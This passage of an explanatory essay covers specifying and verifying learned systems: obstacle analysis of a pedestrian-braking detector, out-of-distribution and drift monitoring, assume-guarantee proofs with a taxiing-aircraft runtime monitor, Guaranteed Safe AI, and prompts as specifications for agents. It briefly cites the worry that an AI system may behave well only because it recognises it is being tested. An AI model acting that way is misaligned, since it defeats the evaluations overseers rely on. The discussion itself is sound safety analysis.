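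The filter is itself a set of assumptions about the world. A filter that admits too much wastes engineers' time on impossible crashes, while one that admits too little discards evidence they need. If Uber's engineers had assumed that people cross only at crosswalks, a filter based on that assumption would have discarded the Tempe accident as spurious. The discarded failures are therefore worth reviewing too, since each plausible one describes a situation that somebody has to keep the car out of.

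Interpreting test failures takes a lot of judgement. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures at the simulator's 50% fog setting as valid because a car could well encounter such fog, but they took failures in extreme fog as a sign that D needed a clearer limit.

### From failures to obstacles

Fifty recorded collisions don't tell an engineer what to fix. Goal-oriented requirements engineering, which starts from what people want and why, has a method for this called obstacle analysis. An obstacle O is a condition that arises from the world and the machine together and that rules out the requirement:

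D(θ), S ⊢ O and O ⇒ ¬R

Engineers group the failures, look for a condition that each group shares, and attach it to the goal that it blocks.

The obstacles for the braking system included "pedestrian too small", "adverse weather" and a third group involving clothing and cluttered backgrounds. In the first two, the car fails to detect a pedestrian, but the faults lie in different places. In fog, the assumption that pedestrians are visible is false, so the engineers have to look at D. A child on a clear day is visible to a human driver, so D holds and the fault is in S, or more exactly in the data that stand in for it.

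Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures by hand, which they note is subjective and would not work for thousands of failures. They cite a 2012 method by Alrajeh and colleagues that derives candidate obstacles from successful and failed runs. An automated grouping could still pick the wrong condition. For example, if every child in the simulator wore dark clothes, the failures would fit "too small" and "too dark" equally well until someone varied size and clothing separately.

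### The braking experiment

The detector was YOLOv5s, a small, fast model for finding objects in images, which had learned from COCO, a public collection of photographs. The simulator was CARLA, which researchers use to test driving software. With weather and clothing held fixed, the detector consistently missed children and found adults fairly reliably. The other experiments gave these results:

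| What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction, place | 25 in all | Unreliable for adults and children |
| Distance and direction | 15 per combination and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance |
| Clothing brightness and contrast | 15 for adults, 15 for children | At least one late stop for an adult; children unreliable |
| 50% fog | 5 for adults, 5 for children | Children missed every time; adults sometimes detected late |

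The team then tried several repairs:

- **A larger model.** YOLOv5m scored 0.55 instead of 0.47 on a standard measure of detection, but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. The car still braked too late at short distances.
- **More data.** Further training on 1,000 labelled images of child pedestrians cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. In 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100%.
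- **A few corrections.** Retraining on 50 labelled failures, of which 45 were for training, raised the detector's confidence by less than 5%. It still missed children and still failed in fog.
- **Cautious braking.** The controller braked gently once the detector was 30% confident of a pedestrian and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) without any retraining.

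Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's late braking on the extra 1.6 milliseconds. At 30 mph a car travels about two centimetres in that time, so the delay can hardly be the whole explanation unless it built up over many images.

The percentages also come from few runs. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 26%. If the team repeated the five fog runs with children after retraining, a system that hits a child in 45% of such runs would have a 1 in 20 chance of completing all five without a collision. The figures for cautious braking include collisions but not needless stops, which are probably more common when the controller acts at 30% confidence.

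A bigger weakness is that the repairs and the tests came from the same simulator. The 1,000 images were of CARLA's own pedestrians, so the detector was trained and tested on simulated children. The team had in effect made the training and deployment distributions match, which nobody can do for a real street. The simulator also makes the original failures ambiguous. The original detector had learned from photographs, and it may have missed the children because they were small or because the simulator draws children badly. Testing it on photographs of real children would help to distinguish these explanations.

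The simulator also contains assumptions about how fog dims an image, how children move and how tyres grip. These hold in every run, so the search can't reveal that one of them is false in the real world. If CARLA renders fog as uniform and real fog is patchy, no number of simulated drives will expose the difference. Bennaceur and colleagues accept that CARLA may not capture real perception, weather and vehicle dynamics. Their experiment involved no practitioners and didn't compare the method with another process, so it is evidence that engineers can carry out the method, but not that it finds more than experienced testers would.

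### When narrowing D is an excuse

The easiest way to fix a failure is to declare the condition in which it happened out of scope, because nobody has to retrain anything. This also always appears to work. If engineers narrow D to exclude every condition in which the car hit somebody, R will have held in every remaining run.

But a statement in D has to be true of the street, and rewriting it doesn't change the street. Suppose the engineers add "visibility is at least 100 metres" to D. Like the driverless shuttle's rain limit, this can hold in use if the car measures visibility and stops safely when visibility falls below that.

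Now suppose they add "no pedestrian is shorter than 1.2 metres". Nobody can keep children off the streets, and the car can't stop itself when one appears, because the fault in question is that it doesn't detect children. This D would be false every day, R would fail as often as before, and the only change would be that the company could call each collision out of scope.

Narrowing D is therefore honest only if a person or device can keep the system inside the new limits. The people who bear the risk should also know about the limits and have a say in them. A rider can choose another taxi on a foggy day, but a pedestrian never agreed to any operating conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues leave the decision to engineers and stakeholders. Their repairs included explicit limits on visibility and weaker guarantees where the detector is unsure, but no stakeholders helped set them.

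### Detecting unusual inputs

Tests end when the product ships, but the world it is used in keeps changing. Many developers therefore add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags unusual inputs. The usual kinds reuse the model itself. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a simple detector flags an input if the highest probability is low. Another kind flags an input if the model's internal features for it are far from those of the training examples.

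Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity is the one developers want. A low probability means that none of the model's labels clearly fits the input. Distant features mean that the input differs from the training examples in the respects the model learned to use. A completely new kind of input may show neither sign. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane happens to have the features the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats.

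In tests of 14 image models, detectors that used the models' uncertainty let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, with thresholds set so that 95% of familiar images passed. Feature-based detectors have a similar problem. A model trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a standard distance measure separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance (AUC 0.537).

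The watch could fail in the same way. If its model responds only to stillness, it will classify a fallen wearer's struggle to get up as exercise. Its confidence will be high and the features will look normal, because the model never learned the feature that distinguishes this case. Cautious braking has the same limit. It helps only when the detector partly recognises a child, so a child detected with 5% confidence triggers no braking.

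Several obvious remedies did not solve the problem in tests by Li and colleagues:

- **Training on examples of the unusual.** Teaching a model to be unsure about a chosen set of odd images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images, which the model should have coped with.
- **A label for "anything else".** A model learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans there correctly, but not hamsters and mice.
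- **Bigger models.** Even a very large model with internet-scale pretraining left an error of over 5% on a hard benchmark that no feature-based detector could remove.

Developers can also model the familiar data and flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues use single numbers to illustrate why this may not work well either. Suppose familiar inputs cluster around 0 and unusual ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability, so it raises false alarms on low numbers that are familiar. Its AUC is about 0.86. A cruder rule that treats higher numbers as more unusual reaches 0.92, but it would score 0.08 if the unusual inputs clustered around −2 instead. Which rule is better depends on where the unusual inputs will fall, and the training data don't contain that information.

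Fang and colleagues studied the theory behind these results in 2022, asking when a detector of unusual inputs can be learned, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis. One necessary condition is that a single rule can do as well as possible on both familiar and unusual inputs. This fails if the two overlap. If a slow slide to the floor sometimes gives the same readings as lying down for a nap, no detector can flag all the slides and let all the naps pass, however much data it has. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Overlap rules out perfect detection under either definition.

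### The same readings with a new meaning

A drift monitor compares a batch of recent readings with the recordings, or with last month's readings, and raises an alarm if the distribution has changed.

Suppose the watch calls for help whenever its readings show a jolt followed by stillness. In one care home this happens 100 times a month, 90 times because a resident has fallen and 10 times because a resident has dropped heavily onto a bed. The home then fits grab rails and buys lower beds. Falls decrease to 40 a month and heavy landings on beds increase to 60, but both still produce the same readings as before. The watch still makes 100 calls a month, but 60 are now false, so R fails because it includes the condition that most alarms are real.

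No monitor of the readings can detect a change that leaves their distribution the same. The monitor's output is a function of the readings, so its distribution also stays the same, and the monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in two domains. When the link between inputs and outcomes changed but the inputs did not, every indicator that worked without labels stayed exactly the same.

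The care home example uses contrived numbers that keep the total at 100. A real change of this kind will often affect the readings slightly too, and a monitor may detect that effect. The monitor may also raise alarms over harmless changes, such as a tighter strap or a resident taking up gardening.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even when the readings do change, we can't tell from them how the watch's performance has changed. Suppose a simple watch reports a fall whenever there is a jolt. Jolts occur in 200 of every 1,000 movements in the recordings, but only 80 of every 1,000 in use. One possible explanation is label shift, where falls are rarer but falls and other movements each produce jolts as often as before. Another is covariate shift, where jolts are rarer but a movement with a jolt is as likely to be a fall as before, and so is a movement without one.

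| Per 1,000 movements | Recordings | In use, if falls are rarer | In use, if jolts are rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolts, and so alarms | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Falls with a jolt | 160 | 32 | 64 |
| Falls without a jolt (missed) | 40 | 8 | 46 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The makers receive the same 80 jolts and 920 quieter movements in both cases. Most alarms are false if falls are rarer, whereas if jolts are rarer, most alarms are real but the watch misses nearly six times as many falls. A statistician can calculate the right figures under either assumption, but can't tell from the readings which one is true.

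Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even someone who knows the exact training distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), and the distribution of inputs in use can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in use only if their assumptions about the change determine q(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input in use. Knowing q(y|x) would be enough to build the best possible model, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original problem. It also follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change.

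In practice, some methods estimate error well under common changes. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the model's confidence. If the model gets 8% of held-out examples wrong, the developers find the confidence level below which 8% of those examples lie. Once the model is in use, they take the share of inputs below that level as the estimated error rate. For newly collected versions of the ImageNet photographs, the best variant's estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average. For images of subgroups absent from the training data, such as new breeds within a familiar kind of animal, they were off by 7 to 18 points. That is still better than rival methods, but the watch's makers are worried about new subgroups, such as people who slide from chairs, who are missing from the recordings.

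More recent methods compare several models with one another. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model with a range of possible weights in its final layer and draw many variants from it. On familiar data, they record how often the variant that differs most from the model's usual answers gives a different answer. After deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if this rate exceeds a level that familiar data reach only 10% of the time. The table gives the share of trials in which the monitor detected a harmful change using a small batch of unlabelled cases.

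| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday images, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

These are good results for so few cases, although the heart disease figures varied widely between repetitions. The monitor also rarely raised an alarm on hospital records where the patients had changed over the years but the model's accuracy hadn't suffered. A plain drift monitor might have raised more. At the 10% setting, a monitor that runs once a day will give a false alarm about every ten days.

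Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees assume, roughly, that harmful changes make the variants disagree. The variants differ only in their final layer, so they all use the same features. If those features capture stillness but not the jolt of a fall, the variants will not disagree when a wearer falls and keeps moving. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, a shared weakness caused all 50 image models to lose most of their accuracy on pixelated photographs, which suggests that this limitation matters.

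### What labels add, and how long they take

The surest way to discover that a reading has changed its meaning is to check it against what happened. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in p(y|x) typically requires labelled data. For the watch, responders could report after each call whether anybody had fallen. These labels would identify false alarms but not missed falls, because responders can't report on falls that produced no call. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) describes labels as scarce and costly to obtain on small devices, including wearables.

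Monitors that use labels often track the model's errors, but they can also miss changes. When falls became rarer in an earlier example, the watch's error rate went down even though half its alarms became false, so a monitor looking for a rise in errors would have missed the change. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) reports two relevant results by Hinder and colleagues. The first is that, under broad conditions, some methods can detect any change in the inputs, given enough data. The second is that no method that uses only the model's errors can detect every change in meaning.

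Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, adds that an alarm is of little use unless it identifies the kind of change. If readings have a new meaning, the developers should retrain. If only the mix of readings has changed, retraining may waste labels. If the new readings hardly overlap with the old, nobody can tell from the data whether their meaning has changed, and the developers have to collect more. Oda estimates the change in inputs and the change in meaning separately and compares the result with standard detectors on artificial data streams:

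- A detector of changed inputs missed every change in meaning.
- One popular error-based detector, DDM, raised false alarms in 80% of the runs in which nothing changed.
- His own method made no mistakes in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

This short paper is by one researcher, Oda, who tested his own method mostly on simple artificial streams. His version of a rival monitor, *WATCH* (2025), detected sharp changes after 34 to 51 examples, while his own method needed at least 500, but it missed three of five subtler changes. Needing 500 examples would matter for the watch, because a care home that checks 20 alarms a month would take more than two years to collect that many labels. Late labels postpone detection further, and in Oda's test, labels that arrived 1,000 examples late delayed the monitor's alarm by exactly 1,000 examples.

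A few labels can be more useful when combined with a model's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predictions in place of labels for most cases, and a small sample of true labels to correct the bias in those predictions. Suppose a second model estimates that 5% of 2,000 alarms were false. Staff check 100 of them and find that 15% were false, where the second model had estimated 5% for those same alarms. The makers add the ten-point difference to the original estimate, which gives 15% for the whole set. The correction doesn't require the second model to be accurate, but it does require staff to pick the 100 alarms at random.

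### Choosing what to monitor

Every monitor here depends on an assumption about how conditions will change, including how fast. If a wearer's movements become 1% gentler each month, a monitor that compares each month with the previous one will probably never raise an alarm, although after three years the movements are 30% gentler. A comparison with the original recordings would show the difference, but it would also flag every harmless change since then. Methods that update the model automatically also depend on assumptions about change. Pavan and colleagues distinguish devices whose conditions change once, at installation, from devices whose conditions keep changing. They divide the second group into devices that should discard old knowledge and devices that must keep it. A method designed for one of these three cases may be wrong for another.

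The premises of a monitor therefore belong in D with the other assumptions, and the makers of the watch can choose monitors by working through the changes they think possible:

| Possible change | Suitable check | What the check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor or a looser strap | Compare readings with the recordings | The change shows up in the readings |
| Falls become rarer | Estimate the share of falls from the readings | Each kind of movement still produces the same readings |
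| Heavy landings on beds replace falls | Ask responders what they found | Responders report honestly and soon |
| Wearers fall in new ways | Ask care staff to log every fall | Staff find out about falls that the watch missed |

None of these covers a change that nobody has imagined. The check that needs the fewest assumptions is to ask a random sample of wearers whether they have fallen and whether the watch called for help. If the makers telephone 1,000 wearers a month and 30 of them have fallen once, a watch that detects 95% of falls will miss one or two on average. It would miss six or more by chance in only about one month in 300, so that many misses would suggest a problem even if nobody knew the cause. The survey still relies on people remembering their falls and answering the telephone, so it leaves out anyone who can't answer because of a fall.

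## Can a learned component be proved safe under stated assumptions?

Tests and monitors cover only some of the cases a system will encounter, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. Nobody can prove that the watch's model detects falls, because no specification defines a fall in terms of sensor readings. But engineers can sometimes prove that the whole system meets R if the model satisfies a stated condition, and then look for evidence that the model satisfies it.

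### Proving the rest of the system

This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose R requires the watch's call for help to connect within 60 seconds of a fall. The controller waits 30 seconds in case the wearer presses "I'm fine". D includes the assumptions that the phone connects within 10 seconds and that nobody who needs help presses the button. R then holds under condition A, that the model reports every fall within 20 seconds (60 − 30 − 10 = 20). A is the weakest condition that guarantees R, because if the model took 21 seconds, the call could connect a second late.

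If S_c is the specification of the hand-written controller, the argument is

D, S_c, A ⊢ R

A takes the place of the specification that nobody could write for the model. The developers get A by working backwards from R, without looking inside the model. They then have to prove that R follows and, separately, show that the model satisfies A, which for the watch still takes tests on real falls. A isn't a specification by Jackson's rule, because it mentions falls, but it defines exactly what the testers have to establish.

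Software engineers used compositional verification before neural networks became common. In 2018, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed it for systems with learned components in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, but they left open how to connect conditions on the network with requirements on the whole system.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to calculate A automatically. It applies the method to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. R requires the aircraft to stay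 within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers separate the parts of the system they can model, which are the controller and the aircraft's movement, from those they can't, which are the network, the camera and the effects of light and weather on the picture. This differs from Jackson's division between machine and world, since each group contains some of both.

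In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway and points left, straight ahead or right. The controller turns each of the nine possible estimates into one of three commands:

- It goes straight on if the estimate is "centre, straight", "left band, pointing right" or "right band, pointing left".
- It turns right if the estimate is "left band, straight", "left band, pointing left" or "centre, pointing left".
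- It turns left for the mirror images of those three.

A turn or a slanting course moves the aircraft one band sideways, unless the turn straightens it up. The researchers first check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then calculate A as follows:

1. They let the network output any estimate at any time, however wrong.
2. They mark as errors the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
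3. They work backwards from the errors and forbid every estimate after which nothing could prevent one.
4. If the same sequence of estimates could have led to several states, they forbid it when any of those states is an error.

A is the set of all sequences that remain allowed. It is the weakest condition on the estimates that guarantees the modelled aircraft stays safe, so a network that violates it may not keep the aircraft safe.

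| Aircraft in the model | Commands that A allows |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any |
| Right band, pointing right | Left |
| Right band, straight | Left or straight on |
| Centre, pointing left | Right or straight on |
| Left band, pointing left | Right |
| Left band, straight | Right or straight on |
| Centre, pointing right | Left or straight on |

The network can be wrong and still satisfy A. For example, if the aircraft is in the right band and points right, the estimate "right band, straight" is false but produces the left turn the aircraft needs. The researchers turn such cases into separate requirements for the network that testers can check one image at a time. These requirements are slightly stricter than A, and the study's industrial partner used them to help work out what to require of the network.

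### Stopping the aircraft when A fails

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet and the camera satisfy A. Instead, a monitor checks each estimate against A while the aircraft is moving and aborts if the estimate violates it.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly estimates that it points left. The controller turns right, and the aircraft is now in the right band, pointing right. If the next estimate is "centre, straight", the controller would keep the aircraft going straight and it would leave the taxiway, so the monitor aborts.

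The monitor needs only the estimates, which the machine always has, so this version of A does satisfy Jackson's restriction on S. It is also small, with 7 states for three bands and 301 for 101 bands. The 101-band version takes 82 seconds to calculate on a laptop. A separate verification program confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violates R while the monitor is running.

To find out how often the monitor would step in, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. They found that the chance of a forbidden estimate approaches certainty as the aircraft taxis longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The error rates printed with the model are high. For example, when the aircraft points straight ahead, the network estimates 30% of the time that it points left. At those rates, the monitor would abort after about 15 estimates on average. The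 aircraft would stay on the taxiway but would seldom reach the runway, which R does not require it to do.

### Pessimistic about the camera, optimistic about the aircraft

The proof allows for any estimate, so it holds in fog, at night and with a dirty lens. Few results about learned components cover so much. But the monitor has no independent measurement of the aircraft's position. It starts from "centre, straight" and calculates each new position from the commands that follow, so it depends on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts.

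If a crosswind pushes the aircraft from the centre into the right band, the monitor still places it in the centre, where any command is safe. If the network then commands a right turn, the monitor allows it and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A slippery surface could have the same effect. So could the grid, because a real aircraft may need several readings to cross a band that the modelled one crosses in one step.

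The proof establishes that R follows from D, S_c and A, but it can't establish D, which here includes the starting position and the effect of each command. The verification program's result isn't evidence for D either, because the program used the same model of the aircraft. Testing D requires driving a real aircraft along a taxiway in the wind and measuring where it goes.

### How far may the world deviate?

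If D is never exactly true, it helps to know how wrong it can be before R fails. Eunsuk Kang's group at Carnegie Mellon University studies this. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define a controller's tolerance as the largest set Δ of deviations under which the requirement still holds:

for every δ in Δ, D(δ), S ⊢ R

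Here δ is a change in the numbers that describe the world, such as friction or a sensor error, and D(δ) is the world with that change. (The formula in the paper uses different letters.)

The lift is simple enough to work out by hand. Its sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor, and R allows the car to stop up to half an inch above or below the floor. If the computer reacts instantly, R holds as long as the car travels between 7.75 and 8.75 inches after the sensor comes on. The distance in D is 8 inches, so brake wear can lengthen it by up to 0.75 inch without violating R. The distance can shorten by only 0.25 inch, so a new brake that stops the car more sharply could violate R sooner than a worn one.

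Deviations also combine. At 40 inches per second, a reaction time of 10 milliseconds uses up 0.4 inch, so the braking distance can then be only 0.35 inch longer than it should be. A table with a separate limit for each number wouldn't show this, which is why tolerance is a set of combinations of deviations.

The owner can now replace "the car travels 8 inches" in D with "the delay and the brake together take between 7.75 and 8.75 inches". This assumption is weaker, so it is more likely to be true, and R still follows. Here the researchers look for the weakest condition on the world, rather than on the learned part as in the taxiing study.

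Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. One must drive a small car between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. The deviations are changes in how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. Calculating the tolerance exactly is intractable for a neural network in a partly random system, so they search for the smallest deviation that makes R fail. An outer search generates deviations, and for each one an inner search looks for the worst drive it can find. R fails if the car crosses a boundary or exceeds the speed limit on that drive.

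The outer search also needs a way to choose its direction. At two points, the worst drives came about equally close to breaking R, but one of them had a noticeably different shape from the worst drive under normal conditions. The researchers take this difference as a sign that a violation is nearer in that direction. In four of the six systems tested, the search found a smaller harmful deviation with this hint than without it.

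For the car, the nearest violation was at a distance of 0.156, where 0 means no deviation. But the search found no violation at a distance of 0.190 in another direction, where the car responded about 17% less to both kinds of command, so a single safety margin would describe this controller badly.

As with the simulated drives of the braking system, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. It also covers only the conditions the engineers chose to vary, which here don't include a crosswind.

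### Guaranteed safe AI

The taxiing proof concerns one aircraft with one job. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs of this kind for much more capable systems. They argue that tests can't rule out rare failures, or a system that behaves well only because it recognises the test. They ask for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
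- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anybody can check.

The world model corresponds to D. The safety specification corresponds to R, despite its name, because it concerns what happens in the world rather than what the machine does at its interface. The verifier checks that R follows. The AI system can remain a black box, since the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

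The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. At Level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world, D, are implicit in the training data, as they are for the fall detector. A developer who moves up from Level 0 starts to write D down. At Level 1 the world model is a learned simulator that nobody can interpret. By Level 3 human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and by Level 4 somebody has proved that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world.

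### Is there an adequate model of an open world?

The main objection is that nobody can write D for the settings that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would need far more data about the present state of the world than anyone can collect. In his example, the Perseverance Mars lander, the guarantee covered the design of the onboard software but not the physical process of landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology some proposals call for is far beyond the state of the art.

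One of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies to this objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is 37%. To keep it at 99%, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000, and somebody has to establish that rate by observing the world.

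Another reply is that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's model may also be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead.

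Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write D down, but doing so doesn't make D more accurate.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model needs to be true but not exact. It can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, and the lift's range of 7.75 to 8.75 inches is another example.

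A range that reflects what is actually known may be too wide to be useful. If all we know about a brake is that the car travels between 7 and 12 inches, no sensor position can satisfy R, because the range is five inches wide and R allows only one inch. The only lift that can be proved safe is then one that doesn't move. A commenter in a forum thread on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues similarly that if the world model can't distinguish code with an unknown security hole from safe code, caution means never running any code.

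In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asked how anybody would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, thought the approach suited closed, well-understood domains but complained that nobody had demonstrated it. He added that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if one had a guarantee. This criticism is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on D and a monitor can sometimes detect that D has become false. Ammann's proposal includes a runtime monitor for this reason.

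Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the paper, replied in the same comments that engineers can often avoid modelling the hard part. With a machine that synthesises DNA, for example, nobody has to prove which sequences are harmless to humans. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the engineers prove that the machine makes nothing else. This is a sensible design, and the proof could be quite strong. D then includes the assumption that everything on the list is harmless, which the board and its biologists must judge.

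Nobody has proposed a usable D for open settings such as conversation, so the critics seem right about those. But many dangerous actions seem to pass through a narrow channel, such as a DNA synthesiser, where, as the defenders argue, a short list can be used instead of a theory of biology.

### Progress to 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British public research agency ARIA, is the largest test of the idea in these sources. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The plan included training specialised AI systems and demonstrating them on physical infrastructure.

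ARIA has since dropped much of that. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the machine-learning phase. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, under which the £18 million set aside for that phase goes to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also abandoned a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

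ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, and doesn't say that world models proved too hard to build. Some first-phase work on physical applications continues, including a project to model pharmaceutical supply chains, but the new projects mostly avoid the disputed question. For software, D mainly concerns how processors behave and how attackers can reach them, and engineers know much more about that than about taxiways or human psychology. Proofs about software have already worked well. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

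Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to audit both carefully.

Developers could also have a machine learn D. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings and build a simplified version that a verifier can work on. It cites research in which the error from this simplification can be measured. But a learned world model is itself a learned component, so D would then rest on the assumption that the training data match the world in which the system is used. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe. A model that learned how an aircraft moves from a year of calm days could predict nearly every flight correctly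 but be wrong about flights in windy weather.

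## Do general-purpose models and agents have an environment that can be specified?

Engineers could model the taxiing aircraft because they knew what it was for, but the developer of a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, doesn't know what it will be used for. The same model may answer a shop's customers, summarise court files and write software. Each use has its own R and depends on its own facts, so when the model is trained there is no single D, S and R from which to build a satisfaction argument.

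They appear later, when a company, called the deployer, puts the model to work. The deployer writes a prompt, which is text the model receives before it starts. It may also connect tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to search a database or make a payment. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

An agent's tools determine which phenomena it shares with its environment. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds reaches the shop's bank account through a single function, so engineers can check everything that passes through that function, as they could with the DNA synthesiser. An agent with a web browser can affect any computer that responds to its requests, and nobody can list all those computers.

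### What a prompt orders and what it asserts

Take a shop whose agent can issue refunds. R is that customers with a right to a refund get one and nobody else does. An invented prompt for it has five lines:

| Line of the prompt | Order or assertion? |
|---|---|
| Refund items that customers send back within 30 days of delivery. | Order |
| Pass any report of an injury to a member of staff. | Order |
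| The customer has logged in. | Assertion |
| The delivery date in the order record is the day the parcel arrived. | Assertion |
| You cannot refund more than £200. | Could be either |

The instructions express what should happen (optative), while the assertions describe what is the case (indicative), so the assertions belong in D. The agent can observe only the order record, not the delivery itself, so the first line works as intended only if the fourth line is true.

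Suppose the courier enters the delivery date when a parcel leaves the depot, three days before it arrives. Customers who send something back 28, 29 or 30 days after receiving it then look late, and the agent refuses them. If 40 of the shop's 1,000 monthly returns come in those three days, the agent wrongly turns away 40 customers a month while following its prompt. Tests with made-up order records wouldn't catch this, because the made-up dates would be right.

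The fifth line is ambiguous. Its author may have meant that the payment system rejects larger sums. If that is false and a customer demands £900, the agent might try the payment because it believes the system will reject it, and the money would leave the account. "Do not refund more than £200" would give the agent a reason not to try, whatever the payment system does. Better still, an engineer can build the limit into the payment system, which makes the assertion true.

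The refund agent reads part of D in its prompt and uses it to decide what to do, whereas a lift controller doesn't read the engineers' assumptions about the brake. A false assertion in the prompt can therefore do harm both by breaking the satisfaction argument and by changing the machine's behaviour.

The orders in the prompt aren't quite a specification in the old sense either. A programmer can build a controller that always cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, but nothing forces a language model to follow its orders. The argument therefore needs the further premise that this model follows these orders in this shop, just as the argument for the aircraft's camera network needs condition A.

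### What developers publish in place of D

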